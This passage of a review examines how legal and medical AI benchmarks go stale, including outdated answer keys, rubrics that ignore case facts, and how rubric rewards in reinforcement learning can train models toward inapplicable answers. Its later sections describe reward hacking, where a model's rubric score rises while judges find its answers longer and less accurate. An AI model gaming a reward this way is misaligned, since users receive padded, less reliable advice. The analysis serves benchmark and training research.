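Most legal benchmarks supply the relevant law on the assumption that it is still in force. Molfetta and colleagues built LEGAL-LINK-EU to test cases where one legal act affects another. It has 1,127 multiple-choice questions about 880 pairs of EU documents from 1953 to 2025. In each pair, one act repeals, corrects, completes or extends the other, or makes it obsolete. Some repeals are only implicit, so the older text contains no notice that it has lapsed.

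The models answered under three conditions: from memory, with the two correct documents, and with altered versions meant to mislead them. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.5% from memory, 97.5% with the correct documents and 14.0% with the misleading ones. GPT-OSS 120B scored 62.6%, 92.5% and 13.4%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the altered documents were leading the models to wrong answers. The prompt allowed them to disregard context that looked misleading.

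Molfetta and colleagues argue that law is especially vulnerable because it depends on authority, but their results are mixed. GPT-OSS 120B withstood misleading medical text much better than misleading legal text, whereas Gemini's medical score fell from 89.7% to 18.8%. The misleading texts were also a harsher test than what a search system would normally return, because a model wrote them to lead the reader to a wrong conclusion, for instance by shifting an effective date. A repealed statute is a genuine document that was not written to deceive, so it may be less persuasive than these texts but also harder to recognise as unreliable.

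*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* explains why search systems return superseded texts. A typical system represents the question and each stored passage as lists of numbers, then returns the passages closest to the question in meaning. The old and new versions of an article of law may differ by a single number, so both are about equally close to the question. The measure of closeness doesn't account for which version was in force on a given date.

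Removing old documents from the collection would not fully solve this. An amending act often contains only the replacement words, so reconstructing the law as it stood on a particular day requires combining a series of acts. Without the old versions, the system also could not answer questions about earlier events. And a court can change what a provision means without changing its text, as in the Indian buyer's case.

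### How a rubric ages

Suppose an expert wrote a rubric in early 2024 for a question about treating advanced bladder cancer. Its positive criteria are worth 20 points, including seven for "Recommends sacituzumab govitecan as a later option". Two answers from 2026 each earn the other 13 points. One follows the old guideline and recommends the drug, while the other follows the 2025 guideline and leaves it out.

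| Answer | 2024 rubric | Old criterion deleted | Criterion turned into a penalty (−7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the old guideline | 20/20 = 1.00 | 13/13 = 1.00 | 6/13 = 0.46 |
| Follows the 2025 guideline | 13/20 = 0.65 | 13/13 = 1.00 | 13/13 = 1.00 |

The old rubric ranks the answers in the wrong order. Deleting the outdated criterion only ties them, because no criterion then penalises the withdrawn recommendation. As with the Californian rule in Berlin, the rubric also needs a negative criterion. This one should deduct points for recommending the drug in this setting, but not for merely mentioning it.

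An answer key goes out of date in the same way as a rubric, and the clearest measured case comes from a multiple-choice test. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), experts compared MedGUIDE, a test based on US cancer guidelines, with the latest editions of those guidelines. They found that 92.2% of the liver cancer questions still matched current guidance, compared with only 43.8% of the questions on the most common type of lung cancer, whose guideline goes through four to six versions a year.

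Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on current guidelines and tested it before and after. The results below are for their most successful training format:

| Test | State of the answer key | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEER-Bench, lung cancer | Current | 44.8% | 58.4% |
| MedGUIDE, liver cancer | Mostly current | 63.1% | 82.1% |
| MedGUIDE, lung cancer | Mostly outdated | 32.7% | 23.2% |

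The model's scores rose on both tests with current answer keys and fell on the one with an outdated key, MedGUIDE's lung cancer questions. Scores on the outdated test fell with all eight updating methods, which ranged from further training to retrieval. A developer who looked only at that test would have concluded that every update had damaged the model.

High scores on an outdated key are suspect for the same reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the lung cancer questions. Even if it got every question with a current answer right, it must also have chosen the outdated answer on a large share of the others:

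$$\frac{85.1 - 43.8}{100 - 43.8} \approx 0.73$$

This may reflect the test more than the model. If a question did not offer the current recommendation as an option, the old one may have been the best choice available. A model answering in free text can give the current recommendation, but it can lose points for doing so if the rubric is outdated.

### The guidelines behind HealthBench Professional

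In *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) compared all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a leading rubric benchmark, with published guidance to find out how much the benchmark depends on guidelines. They found that guidelines supported 881 criteria and contradicted 28. Another 67 had no counterpart in the guidelines, nine fell under "evidence gap" and 150 were not clinical.

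The 28 contradictions are under 3% of the clinical criteria, and the counts don't show what explains them. The physician may have used an older edition of the guideline, followed another country's, or had a good reason to depart from it, as doctors often do when a patient has several illnesses. Guideline changes since the benchmark's publication probably don't explain many of the 28, because OpenAI released it only in April 2026 and the audit appeared at a conference the same year. Finding the explanation would require checking each contradiction against the edition and country of the guideline involved, which is feasible for 28 criteria.

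The 881 criteria that agree with a guideline matter more for the future of the benchmark. They make up 89% of the clinical criteria, and each may need checking when its guideline changes. The 89% figure also worries Kaul and Khurshid, who suspect that experts writing criteria defer to guidelines and leave out what they know from practice, even though guidelines simplify treatment and are slow to change. Either problem makes agreement with a guideline weaker evidence that a criterion is right than it first appears.

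Finding the criteria that a revision affects is needlessly hard. *GAPS* (2025), which introduced a competing medical benchmark, criticizes the original HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and the medical evidence. Without one, a maintainer who hears about the urology guideline has to search the benchmark for every criterion that depends on it. GAPS generates its criteria from guidelines and can trace each to a source, so a maintainer can find the affected ones, though they go out of date just as quickly. An expiry date on each criterion would also prompt maintainers to check whether it is still current.

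The usual check on a grader, comparing its judgements with clinicians', does not detect reliance on outdated guidelines either. Kaul and Khurshid reanalysed 5,105 HealthBench examples in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had judged whether an answer was factually accurate. All three agreed on 3,380 of them, or 66.2%. Kaul and Khurshid point out that this agreement is compatible with very different levels of accuracy, because the data contain no independent record of the truth. If the clinicians and the model had all learned the same superseded recommendation, they would agree and all be wrong.

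### Graders that do not know recent evidence

A criterion can stay current by not naming a specific rule. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which uses a common set of criteria for many medical questions, includes one requiring the response to follow "the latest clinical guidelines related to the condition". But like other generic criteria, this criterion relies on what the grader knows.

In practice, "latest" then means the latest edition in the grader's training data. GPT-4.1, the original HealthBench grader, came out in April 2025, so its training data is unlikely to include that year's urology guideline. It could credit an answer recommending sacituzumab govitecan for bladder cancer as following the latest guidance, and mark an answer that omits the drug as incomplete. Guan and colleagues' results suggest that this risk begins well before the training cutoff. Rewriting an outdated specific criterion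 corrects it, but this generic one goes wrong whenever the grader's knowledge is out of date.

A newer grader would help for a while, but its scores would be harder to compare with earlier ones. Giving the grader the current guideline is a more direct solution. Someone must then check that the guideline is current, since the models in Bergamaschi and colleagues' study did worse with an old edition than with none.

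In their main experiment, Farrow and colleagues found that invented studies often left rubric scores unchanged. They also tried criteria aimed at particular kinds of error, which caught more of the inserted errors but also flagged some of the original answers. The graders sometimes flagged real studies as fabricated when the studies were published after the grader's training data ended.

A grader working from memory can't distinguish a study that doesn't exist from one it has never encountered. It may therefore penalize an answer for fabricating evidence when the answer cites the trial that led to a guideline change, without penalizing an answer that relies on older, better-known trials. The grader has to look the study up to apply the penalty fairly.

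## Correct rules that do not fit the client or patient

A rule can be current and from the right country but still not fit the facts of the case. The client may fall under an exception, or the patient may have a condition that makes the usual treatment dangerous. A criterion that only names the correct rule can credit an answer that overlooks this, because the rule is worded the same whether or not it applies.

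### One membership, five ways to pay

The Berlin parents could end the contract by refusing to approve it, partly because the price was well above pocket money. If the membership instead cost €24 a year and the 16-year-old had already paid all of it from pocket money, the contract would be binding from the start under section 110 of the German Civil Code, and the parents could not end it by refusing approval. The section applies when a minor fulfils their side of a contract with money that the parents provided for that purpose or for the minor to spend freely. Money from someone else counts only if the parents agreed to it.

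"Performs" means pays in full, so a minor who buys something in instalments is not bound until the last one. If a membership divides naturally into months, lawyers usually treat it as binding for the months already paid. With German law and the date held constant, the family's position still depends on the payment:

| How the 16-year-old paid | Is the contract binding? | What the parents can do |
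|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Only if they approve it | Refuse approval |
| All €24 from pocket money | Yes, from the start | Use the cancellation rights that any customer has |
| €6 of the €24, with instalments to come | Not yet | Refuse approval and ask for the €6 back |
| €2 for each separate month | Usually for the paid months only | Refuse approval for later months |
| All €24, from a gift they knew nothing about | Only if they approve it | Refuse approval |

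Even the second row depends on whether the parents had forbidden online memberships beforehand. If they had, the pocket money was probably not free for that use, and the provider could not rely on section 110.

The repaired Berlin rubric uses the correct jurisdiction but does not account for the payment. It gives eight points for stating that the contract takes effect only if the parents approve it. For the family in the second row, an answer with that rule and the usual practical advice scores 20/20, although it leads the parents to contest a contract that already binds their child. An answer that correctly explains section 110 can score at most 12/20 because it misses those eight points.

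Medicine has many similar cases. Propranolol is a standard drug for preventing migraine, but doctors avoid it in patients with asthma because it can narrow the airways. Recommending it to such a patient is dangerous, even though the statement "Propranolol can prevent migraine" is true in every country.

### Ignored, missing and assumed facts

An answer can go wrong on the facts in three ways:

| Failure | Membership | Migraine |
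|---|---|---|
| Ignored fact | The parents mention the full payment, and the answer tells them to refuse approval | The patient mentions asthma, and the answer recommends propranolol |
| Missing fact | The parents do not mention payment, and the answer neither asks about it nor allows for it | The patient does not mention asthma, and the answer neither asks about it nor warns of it |
| Assumed fact | The answer says "since nothing has been paid yet" when nobody said so | The answer says "since you are otherwise healthy" when nobody said so |

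An ignored fact is the easiest to prove, because anyone can compare the answer with the question. When a decisive fact is missing, the answer can be right only by luck. If the answer states an assumption about that fact, the parents can read "since nothing has been paid yet" and notice the mistake, which they can't do if the answer never mentions payment.

A grader using the criterion "States that a minor's contract needs the parents' approval" would catch none of these failures. The same sentence would meet the criterion in all five rows of the payment table, whether the answer used the payment, overlooked it or made it up. Adding the exception to the criterion helps only a little, because an answer could state both the rule and section 110 without telling the parents which one applies to their case.

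A criterion on applying the rule includes the relevant fact from the case and its consequence. For the family that has paid, it could be "Concludes that refusing approval will not undo the contract, because the 16-year-old has paid in full from pocket money". To meet this criterion, an answer must identify the payment in the question, match it to the condition in section 110 and state the result. For the migraine patient, the criterion could be "Advises against propranolol because of the patient's asthma".

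These criteria work only when the question states the fact. If the parents never mention payment, the criterion should instead reward an answer that asks how the 16-year-old paid or explains why that matters. Answers that assume a fact should lose points under a negative criterion, like the one Chen and colleagues wrote for treating money between friends as an agreed loan.

### Stating the law and applying it in PRBench

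PRBench separates these skills in its categories. Akyürek and colleagues define "Legal Accuracy" by whether the statement of the law is "applicable, correct, and complete". Their "Application of Law to the Facts" category concerns what the law requires or permits "given these specific facts". The New Hampshire rubric has criteria in matching pairs:

| States the law (Legal Accuracy) | Applies it to the client (Application of Law to the Facts) |
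|---|---|
| The statute protects speech only if the speaker reasonably believes that nobody will intercept it (+8) | The officer had no reasonable belief of this kind in a public place (+8) |
| The charge requires a knowing intent to break the statute (+8) | The client intended to record an illegal search, so the charge fails on intent (+8) |

Ten of this rubric's criteria concern application, and they carry about half of the available points. An answer that described New Hampshire law perfectly but never mentioned the driveway, the search or the officer could therefore score no more than about 0.5. This is a much better safeguard than the Berlin rubric has, but an answer can still earn the other half of the points while leaving the lawyer to apply the law to the facts.

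Akyürek and colleagues chart scores by category for the six best models. They say that models do better at following instructions and giving practical help than at correctness and domain-specific diligence. They report that GPT-5 led on legal accuracy and handling uncertainty, and they name a strong performer in every other legal category except application of law to the facts. Their commentary therefore doesn't show whether models apply the law less well than they state it. They also report that models often reach correct conclusions through incomplete reasoning, a description that fits answers that state a rule and skip to the result.

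An experiment with web search gives some indirect evidence. Search can supply more law but no more facts about the client, and the experts had designed the tasks to need no outside tools. On the harder half of the legal tasks, search raised o3's score from 0.352 to 0.398, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.297 to 0.255, and barely changed GPT-5's. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to models that relied on outside sources and failed to give a cohesive answer. They ran each test only once, so the smaller differences may be noise, but better access to the rules did not solve the problem.

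### Genuine law on the wrong facts

*PLAWBENCH* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, tests whether a model identifies the key facts as well as the legal issues. It has 850 questions on public legal consultation, case analysis and document drafting, graded with about 12,500 rubric items. None of the 27 models tested performed strongly. This result combines all types of rubric item, so it does not show whether a model missed facts or did not know the law.

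*LexAgentHallu* classifies the errors themselves. It has 3,414 questions and sorts errors into 27 subclasses, 19 of them about legal content. Several match the failures above:

| Subclass | Example | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fact omission | Overlooks that the defendant is a state official, and so misses a bribery charge | Ignored fact |
| Element–fact mismatch | Finds that a party acted in good faith, although the question says the party knew the truth | Ignored fact |
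| Fact fabrication | States that a couple divorced by agreement, when the question does not | Assumed fact |

The good-faith example comes from the doctrine of apparent agency. Under this doctrine, a contract can bind a company even if the signer only seemed to have authority, but the other side must have believed the signer had it. In the example, the model states this rule correctly but gets the case wrong. A criterion that checked for the rule would still give it full credit.

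The "citation–content misapplication" subclass in *LexAgentHallu* covers both real sources that do not apply to the case and real sources whose content the model describes wrongly. In the paper's example, a model describes a source wrongly by citing an article on marital property as though it governed marital debts, which would be an error for any couple. A count of this subclass would therefore mix errors of applicability with mistakes about what the law says, which makes the subclass less useful than its name suggests.

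None of the 27 subclasses covers a failure to ask for a missing fact. "Premature closure" is the closest, but it describes a model that settles on a conclusion without weighing the alternatives. Many of the questions come from examinations, which normally supply all the facts a candidate needs, whereas a client's first message rarely includes all the relevant facts.

When the tested systems chose the correct answer to an objective question, their reasoning still contained at least one error of legal content 68% of the time on average. This figure counts a wrong paragraph number the same as a misread fact, so it doesn't measure how often the systems misapplied the law. The questions are also unusually hard, since *LexAgentHallu* kept closed-ended questions only if six other models had failed them on all four attempts. Still, the result supports Kuzma's premise that valid and invalid arguments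 often reach the same conclusion.

Three of the four agent frameworks gave models a tool for checking whether a statute fits a set of facts, while the fourth, LRAS, relied on search. The share of runs with application errors was about 7 to 8 percentage points higher for LRAS than for the others. The tool may have helped, but the LRAS models were also smaller and trained differently, and *LexAgentHallu* attributes the gap to their training.

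### Medical errors that depend on the patient

Besides missed contraindications, two of the errors that Farrow and colleagues inserted into medical answers concern whether the advice fits the patient. The first is overgeneralisation, which extends a finding about one group to a wider group. In their example, evidence that a drug helps people with severe, treatment-resistant depression becomes a claim that it treats depression. The second is failing to ask for information or order a test that the case requires.

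For the nine examples of each error, the two reviewers' reported percentages imply these verdicts on whether it could change the patient's care:

| Error | Both said yes | Split | Both said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed contraindication | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Overgeneralisation | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Failure to seek information | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The samples are tiny, but the order makes sense. A contraindicated drug is wrong for the patient as described, while the harm from an unasked question depends on what the patient would have said. If the migraine patient does not have asthma, failing to ask about it does no harm. A reviewer without the full history can't tell whether the omission did harm, so a low rating here does not show that asking is unimportant.

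HealthBench's rubrics usually caught only one of these three errors, missed contraindications, which reviewers also took most seriously. For the other two, the original answer scored higher than the version with the error no more than half the time. Deleting "severe, treatment-resistant" leaves the drug's name in place, so the answer still meets a criterion that rewards naming the drug.

The better result for contraindications may also overstate how well rubrics detect them, because inserting a contraindicated drug can remove a safer one from the answer. In the case of the child's ear infection, a criterion that named paracetamol or ibuprofen would catch the switch to aspirin without mentioning the child's age. The danger is greater when the rubric's author makes the same mistake as the model. If the author overlooks the asthma and writes "Recommends propranolol", the unsafe answer gains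 points.

Checking claims against published evidence would not reliably expose an ignored fact either, because sources on migraine would support the statement that propranolol prevents it, even if the drug is wrong for that patient. The check would also miss a question the model failed to ask, because an unasked question is not a claim. When Farrow and colleagues tried a fact-checking program on answers with tied scores, they excluded omissions, including failures to seek information.

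HealthBench has criteria on asking for missing facts, and the best models still do worst on this kind of criterion in its successor. The value of such a criterion depends on whether it names the missing fact. The generic rubric by Farrow and colleagues has a criterion for requesting missing information or pointing out the gap in the answer's own knowledge, so "I can't be sure without knowing more about you" would probably pass. The same sentence would fail a criterion such as "Asks whether the patient has asthma or another breathing problem."

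### The cost of asking

A lawyer or doctor could object that almost any fact might matter. A reply that asked the parents about every possible exception, or the migraine patient about every organ, would be useless. They may also not know the answers, and asking wastes time in an emergency.

The objection is right about answers that ask for everything. It doesn't justify ignoring a fact that the person has already given, and it leaves room for asking about the few missing facts that would change the advice. Let *p* be the probability that a missing fact makes the usual advice wrong, *L* the harm if the person then follows that advice, and *c* the cost to the reader of one more question or condition. The answer should raise the fact when

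$$p \times L > c$$

The warning "do not take this if you have asthma" passes the test because asthma is common, an attack can kill, and the warning takes only a few seconds to read. Section 110 also passes for a cheap membership, since a 16-year-old may well have paid with pocket money. For a €2,000 purchase, *p* is so small that a short answer could leave the exception out. Each addition also raises *c*, because a reader who faces twenty warnings may overlook the one that matters.

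Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but an expert writing a rubric can usually rank the missing facts. *LexAgentHallu* uses a similar cut-off for legal exceptions, counting an omitted exception as an error only if the exception would decide the outcome.

Rubrics also undervalue clarifying questions. In PRBench, about 30% of conversations have several turns, but the expert's criteria apply only to the model's final response. A model that asks "How did your child pay?" in that response never receives a reply, so it can earn points for the question but none for the advice that would have followed. In a real chat, the parents would answer in one line. When only one response is graded, it is usually best to explain how the advice depends on the missing fact and then ask about it.

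### When a conditional answer deserves full credit

Akyürek and colleagues allow for this in their "Handling Uncertainty" category, which credits highlighted assumptions, follow-up questions and alternative scenarios that show how the law applies to different facts. Whether a conditional answer should earn full credit depends on what the person has already said. For the €24 membership, a fair rubric would treat four answers as follows:

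| Answer | Question says the fee is paid in full from pocket money | Question says nothing is paid | Question does not mention payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuse approval" | No credit for the conclusion | Full credit | Partial credit |
| "The contract is binding" | Full credit | No credit for the conclusion | Partial credit |
| "If your child paid in full from pocket money, it is binding. If nothing is paid, refuse approval" | Partial credit | Partial credit | Full credit |
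| "How did your child pay?" | No credit | No credit | Partial credit |

The conditional answer is accurate in all three columns, but it deserves full credit only in the last. When the parents have said how their child paid, a conditional answer leaves them to work out which outcome applies, which the model should have done. It is also a hedge, since a model that always listed both outcomes would never be wrong.

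When an answer depends on conditions, the person must be able to tell which one applies. Parents can find out whether the money was pocket money, but most could not apply the condition "if the minor has effected performance within the meaning of section 110". If finding out requires a test or a professional opinion, the answer should say how to get one. The conditions must also cover the likely cases. For a membership sold in instalments, an answer that covers only full payment and no payment would be incomplete, but a brief note about part-payment would fix this.

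Urgent advice should come before anything that depends on the patient's details. If someone has sudden chest pain, the answer should first tell them to call an ambulance, which is right whatever their medical history, and then discuss whether aspirin is safe for them. An answer that opens with questions about allergies should lose points even if the questions are relevant.

PRBench requires each criterion to test exactly one thing, so an expert may write one criterion for the paid case and another for the unpaid case. A lenient grader may then give half the points to "Refuse approval", which presents one outcome as the only one. The expert can avoid this by including the condition in each criterion, as in "States that the parents can refuse approval if nothing is paid".

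Some conditional answers contain no usable condition. "Propranolol is suitable unless contraindicated" is true of every patient, including one with asthma, so no patient can use it to decide whether to take the drug.

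## What models learn when such criteria are used as a reward

Developers also use rubric scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If the reward is a rubric score, a criterion that credits the Californian answer in Berlin can train the model to give other families answers that do not apply to them.

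### From a score to an advantage

A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's answers with one another:

1. The model answers the same question several times, often 8 or 16.
2. A grader scores every answer against the question's rubric.
3. A program subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
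4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

For an answer with reward *R*, a group mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, the advantage is

$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model answers the Berlin family's question four times, twice under German law and twice under Californian law. The rubric doesn't test which law applies, and all four answers score 0.9. Every advantage is then zero, so this question doesn't correct the model. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) identify such ties as a general weakness of the method in *ConRub-Med*.

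Now suppose that the two Californian answers also meet a generic criterion, such as "The answer is clearly organised", and score 1.0. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05:

$$A_{\text{Californian}} = \frac{1.0 - 0.95}{0.05} = +1, \qquad A_{\text{German}} = \frac{0.9 - 0.95}{0.05} = -1$$

Training now favours answers that apply the wrong law. Some programs divide by the slightly larger sample standard deviation, which gives ±0.87, but training still favours the same answers.

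The size of the gap hardly affects the advantages. If the extra criterion had added only 0.01, they would still be +1 and −1, because the standard deviation would shrink too. A trivial criterion can therefore determine the advantages when it is the only one on which the answers differ. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoRubric* that a criterion stops affecting the advantages once every answer meets it, so this becomes more likely as training goes on. For example, a model soon learns to mention that contracts with minors may not be binding, and other criteria then determine which answers it learns from.

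Zhu and colleagues' version also gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so training reinforces the Californian rule along with the clear organisation that earned the extra points.

Rare answers have larger advantages, whether positive or negative. If only one of 16 answers follows German law and it scores 0.9 while the rest score 1.0, its advantage is about −3.9. If the rubric rewarded the German rule instead, the same answer could get +3.9. But if none of the 16 follows German law, training on that question can't reinforce the use of German law, even with a perfect rubric.

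These examples assume that only the inapplicable answers meet the extra criterion. If clear organisation were unrelated to the choice of law, the German answers would benefit just as often, and the effects would roughly cancel over many questions. Training makes a model systematically worse only if answers that ignore the context tend to score higher.

### What the incentive favours

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. When criteria leave out the case context, three habits could raise a model's score without helping the person who asked.

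One habit models learn from such a reward is stating the most common rule with confidence. A grader is likely to recognise that rule, and it will satisfy a criterion that doesn't specify a context. A careful answer that says the rule depends on the country may score no higher, or may lose points for lacking a clear conclusion.

Models can also learn to list general points, since each one might meet a criterion. If the rubric has no penalty for wrong or irrelevant points, adding more can raise the score but not lower it.

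The model may also stop asking questions, because it can earn the points for practical advice by guessing how the child paid, and would miss them by asking.

These are predictions from the arithmetic, and a different rubric would change them. For example, a rubric that rewards clarifying questions would encourage the model to ask them.

### The first gains from rubric rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out the basic method for training on question-specific criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions. A stronger model wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o mini graded 16 answers at a time. In one version, the reward was the share of the rubric's total weight that an answer earned. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10.

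The second version did best, scoring up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on 1-to-10 ratings given without a rubric. A similar experiment in science raised scores on a difficult multiple-choice test by 7%. That test has an answer key, so the gain can't come entirely from matching a rubric better.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model on four generic criteria, which required every answer to be correct, complete, concise and helpful. This model did worse than the models trained on question-specific criteria. They attribute this to requirements and common errors that the generic criteria did not cover.

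Removing negative criteria, however, did not change the HealthBench score, which stayed at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at writing negative criteria because they have to predict which mistakes an answer will make. Another possible reason is their published prompt, which tells the model to begin each negative criterion with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". In their medical example, the only negative criterion penalises an answer for not mentioning the risk of correcting a patient's blood acidity too quickly, which a positive criterion already covers. Penalising an omission in this way does not discourage the model from stating a wrong rule.

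### More complete but less accurate

The most direct evidence of harm comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They use "reward hacking" to mean that a model earns more reward while moving away from the quality the reward should measure. They distinguish between hacking caused by a grader that applies the criteria badly and hacking caused by a rubric that omits something important.

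To study the grader, the researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked the grader's verdicts. At regular intervals, the researchers counted the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met but all three checkers rejected. On medical questions, the weak grader's rate of such mistakes rose from 39% to 65% during training, while the stronger grader's stayed between 15% and 21%.

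Across all the runs, 21% of the mistaken credits went to answers that were merely on the right topic. Another 17% went to answers that made the main claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion required. Such mistakes could make even a well-written criterion ineffective. For the €24 membership, a grader might credit "The parents can refuse approval" when the criterion also requires the condition "if nothing is paid".

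Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from before and after training with the stronger grader. The three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The next table shows how their ratings without rubrics changed, on a scale from 1 to 7. The second column is for the same trained model on HealthBench.

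| Quality | Medical test questions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The model's official HealthBench score rose by about 45%, from 0.212 to 0.308, but the judges found its answers less accurate and slightly worse overall. A developer who tracked only the rubric score would have missed this decline.

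The balance of the rubrics may explain this. In the training rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. On HealthBench, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%, and the losses were smaller. The average answer to the medical test questions grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When the model met more of the criteria that reward content, it tended to make more claims and more false ones, but the share of its claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria it met. The model may have become less accurate mainly because it said more.

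The study's judges were language models, and for the comparison without rubrics, the researchers told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is reasonable, but it makes the judges more likely to prefer the original model's short answers. The researchers also trained only once with each setting, and they call their explanation correlational because they did not change the balance of the criteria and train again. The results show that training on rubrics can make answers more complete and less accurate, at least in the judges' view, but they don't establish that unbalanced criteria were the cause.

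### Separating wrong answers from missing ones

An ordinary grader gives zero points whether an answer omits the German rule or contradicts it. The grader in Zhu and colleagues' *ConRub-Med* separates the two cases by labeling the content for each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). The reward is the average of these scores, minus a penalty for very long answers.

Suppose the criterion is "States that the contract takes effect only if the parents approve it". The German answer earns +1, an answer that doesn't say who must approve earns 0, and the Californian answer earns −1. The expert no longer has to predict the Californian mistake and write a penalty for it. But if the criterion is "States that contracts with minors may not be binding", the Californian answer meets it and earns +1. The method therefore works only if the criterion states the local rule.

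Averaging can also hide an error. An answer with one correct claim and two missing ones has the same average, 1/3, as an answer with two correct claims and one wrong one. When all eight answers to a question receive exactly the same reward, a second grader compares them in pairs, mainly on medical correctness. It may consider clear errors that no criterion covers, so a similar legal grader that knew German law could separate the four answers that scored 0.9. The legal grader would not help when the Californian answers score 1.0, because the rewards are no longer equal.

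Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,166 questions. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, it scored 32.7 with ordinary grading, 36.4 with the three labels, and 39.0 when the pairwise comparisons were added. Its results on tests with fixed answers changed much less:

| Test | Before training | After training | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (rubrics) | 6.3 | 39.0 | 10.6 |
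| MedXpertQA | 16.6 | 17.0 | 37.2 |
| MedMCQA | 57.5 | 59.1 | 79.8 |
| PubMedQA | 76.4 | 71.8 | 73.4 |

After training, the small model scored almost four times as high as Claude on the rubric test but less than half as high on MedXpertQA, a test of expert medical knowledge. Training seems to have taught it much more about what a high-scoring answer should contain than about medicine. This can help a patient who needs a clear warning that the model could already give, but it does little for one whose treatment depends on a fact the model hasn't learned.

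### Generic rewards can improve answers

Model trainers could reply that rubric rewards work even when the criteria are broad. *Health-SCORE* gives the best support for this. Its 29 reusable criteria group the ones that physicians wrote for HealthBench's conversations about health data. For each question, a model selects the relevant criteria, about 11 on average, and the reward weights them equally.

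To avoid testing the model on its own reward, the researchers scored it with the physicians' original criteria. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.345 after training on criteria selected for each question from a set of 29. It scored 0.321 after training on criteria that GPT-4.1 had written for each question, and 0.278 after training on a single criterion about following instructions. Training on the selected criteria gave results close to those from training on the physicians' own criteria, which cost far more to write. The criteria had to be selected for each question, because using all 29 every time gave a score of only 0.051.

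The test conversations were new to the model, but their rubrics probably helped to shape the reward. The researchers checked 500 assignments of criteria to groups, which they describe as 10% of the total. That implies a total of about 5,000, which matches the number of criteria in all 477 health-data conversations, including the test conversations. *Health-SCORE* also did well on a separate Chinese benchmark, where this problem does not arise.

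Other studies report similar gains. Guan, Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on fixed, model-written rubrics, and its HealthBench score rose from 34.2 to 38.9 under a grader unrelated to the one used in training. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's HealthBench-Hard score from 5.2% to 22.9% by training it on physician-checked data.

Generic criteria can also discourage the predicted bad habits. *Health-SCORE* includes criteria that penalize long answers and invented clinical facts, and one that requires the model to ask for clarification when a task is underspecified. After training, the model's answers averaged 364 tokens (words or parts of words), down from 683. In one printed example, a parent describes a child's ear infection and asks for a clinical note. The original model adds possible examination findings that nobody reported, such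 as a bulging eardrum, while the trained model keeps to what the parent wrote. One chosen example doesn't show how often a generic criterion prevents assumed facts.

The same list contains "The answer should provide a combination therapy." Combination therapy is right for some diseases but wrong for a patient who needs a single drug, so the reward depends on the selecting model leaving this criterion out in such cases. Two other criteria cover contraindications and poor organ function, but none of the 29 mentions the patient's country.

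Broad rewards can raise scores and make some answers better. But most of the evidence is rubric scores, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that such a score can rise while accuracy falls. Answers may therefore become less applicable to the case even when their scores rise.

### No direct measurement of applicability

None of the studies reviewed here counted applicability errors before and after rubric training, and none trained a model on legal questions. Mahmoud and colleagues come closest, but their judges rated factual correctness as a whole. Those ratings would not distinguish a false claim about insulin from a true claim about a treatment unavailable in the patient's country, and a judge might miss the second problem.

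Later work on reward hacking could miss the same problem. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) grades correctness separately from how much of the rubric an answer covers, which should expose a model that gains points by adding false claims. But it counts a claim as correct if the prompt, the rubric or reliable knowledge of the field supports it. If the rubric for the Berlin family follows Californian law, an answer that does the same could get full marks for both coverage and correctness.

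## Criteria and grading methods that test whether an answer applies

A rubric will keep rewarding an answer that applies Californian law to a case in Berlin until some part of the scoring depends on the context of the case. That part can be the wording of a criterion, the way the points add up, the choice of questions, or a separate check on the answer's claims. Each option requires expert time or computing, and researchers have tested most of them only on related problems such as factual error.

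### Writing the context into the criterion

An answer meets a context-bound criterion only if it gives the rule that applies to the stated place, date and facts. Such a criterion works best alongside a negative one for the wrong rule that a model is most likely to give. The invented criteria below use two cases discussed earlier, the person who lost a lawsuit against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and the child with an ear infection.

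| | Appeal against a federal agency | Child's ear infection |
|---|---|---|
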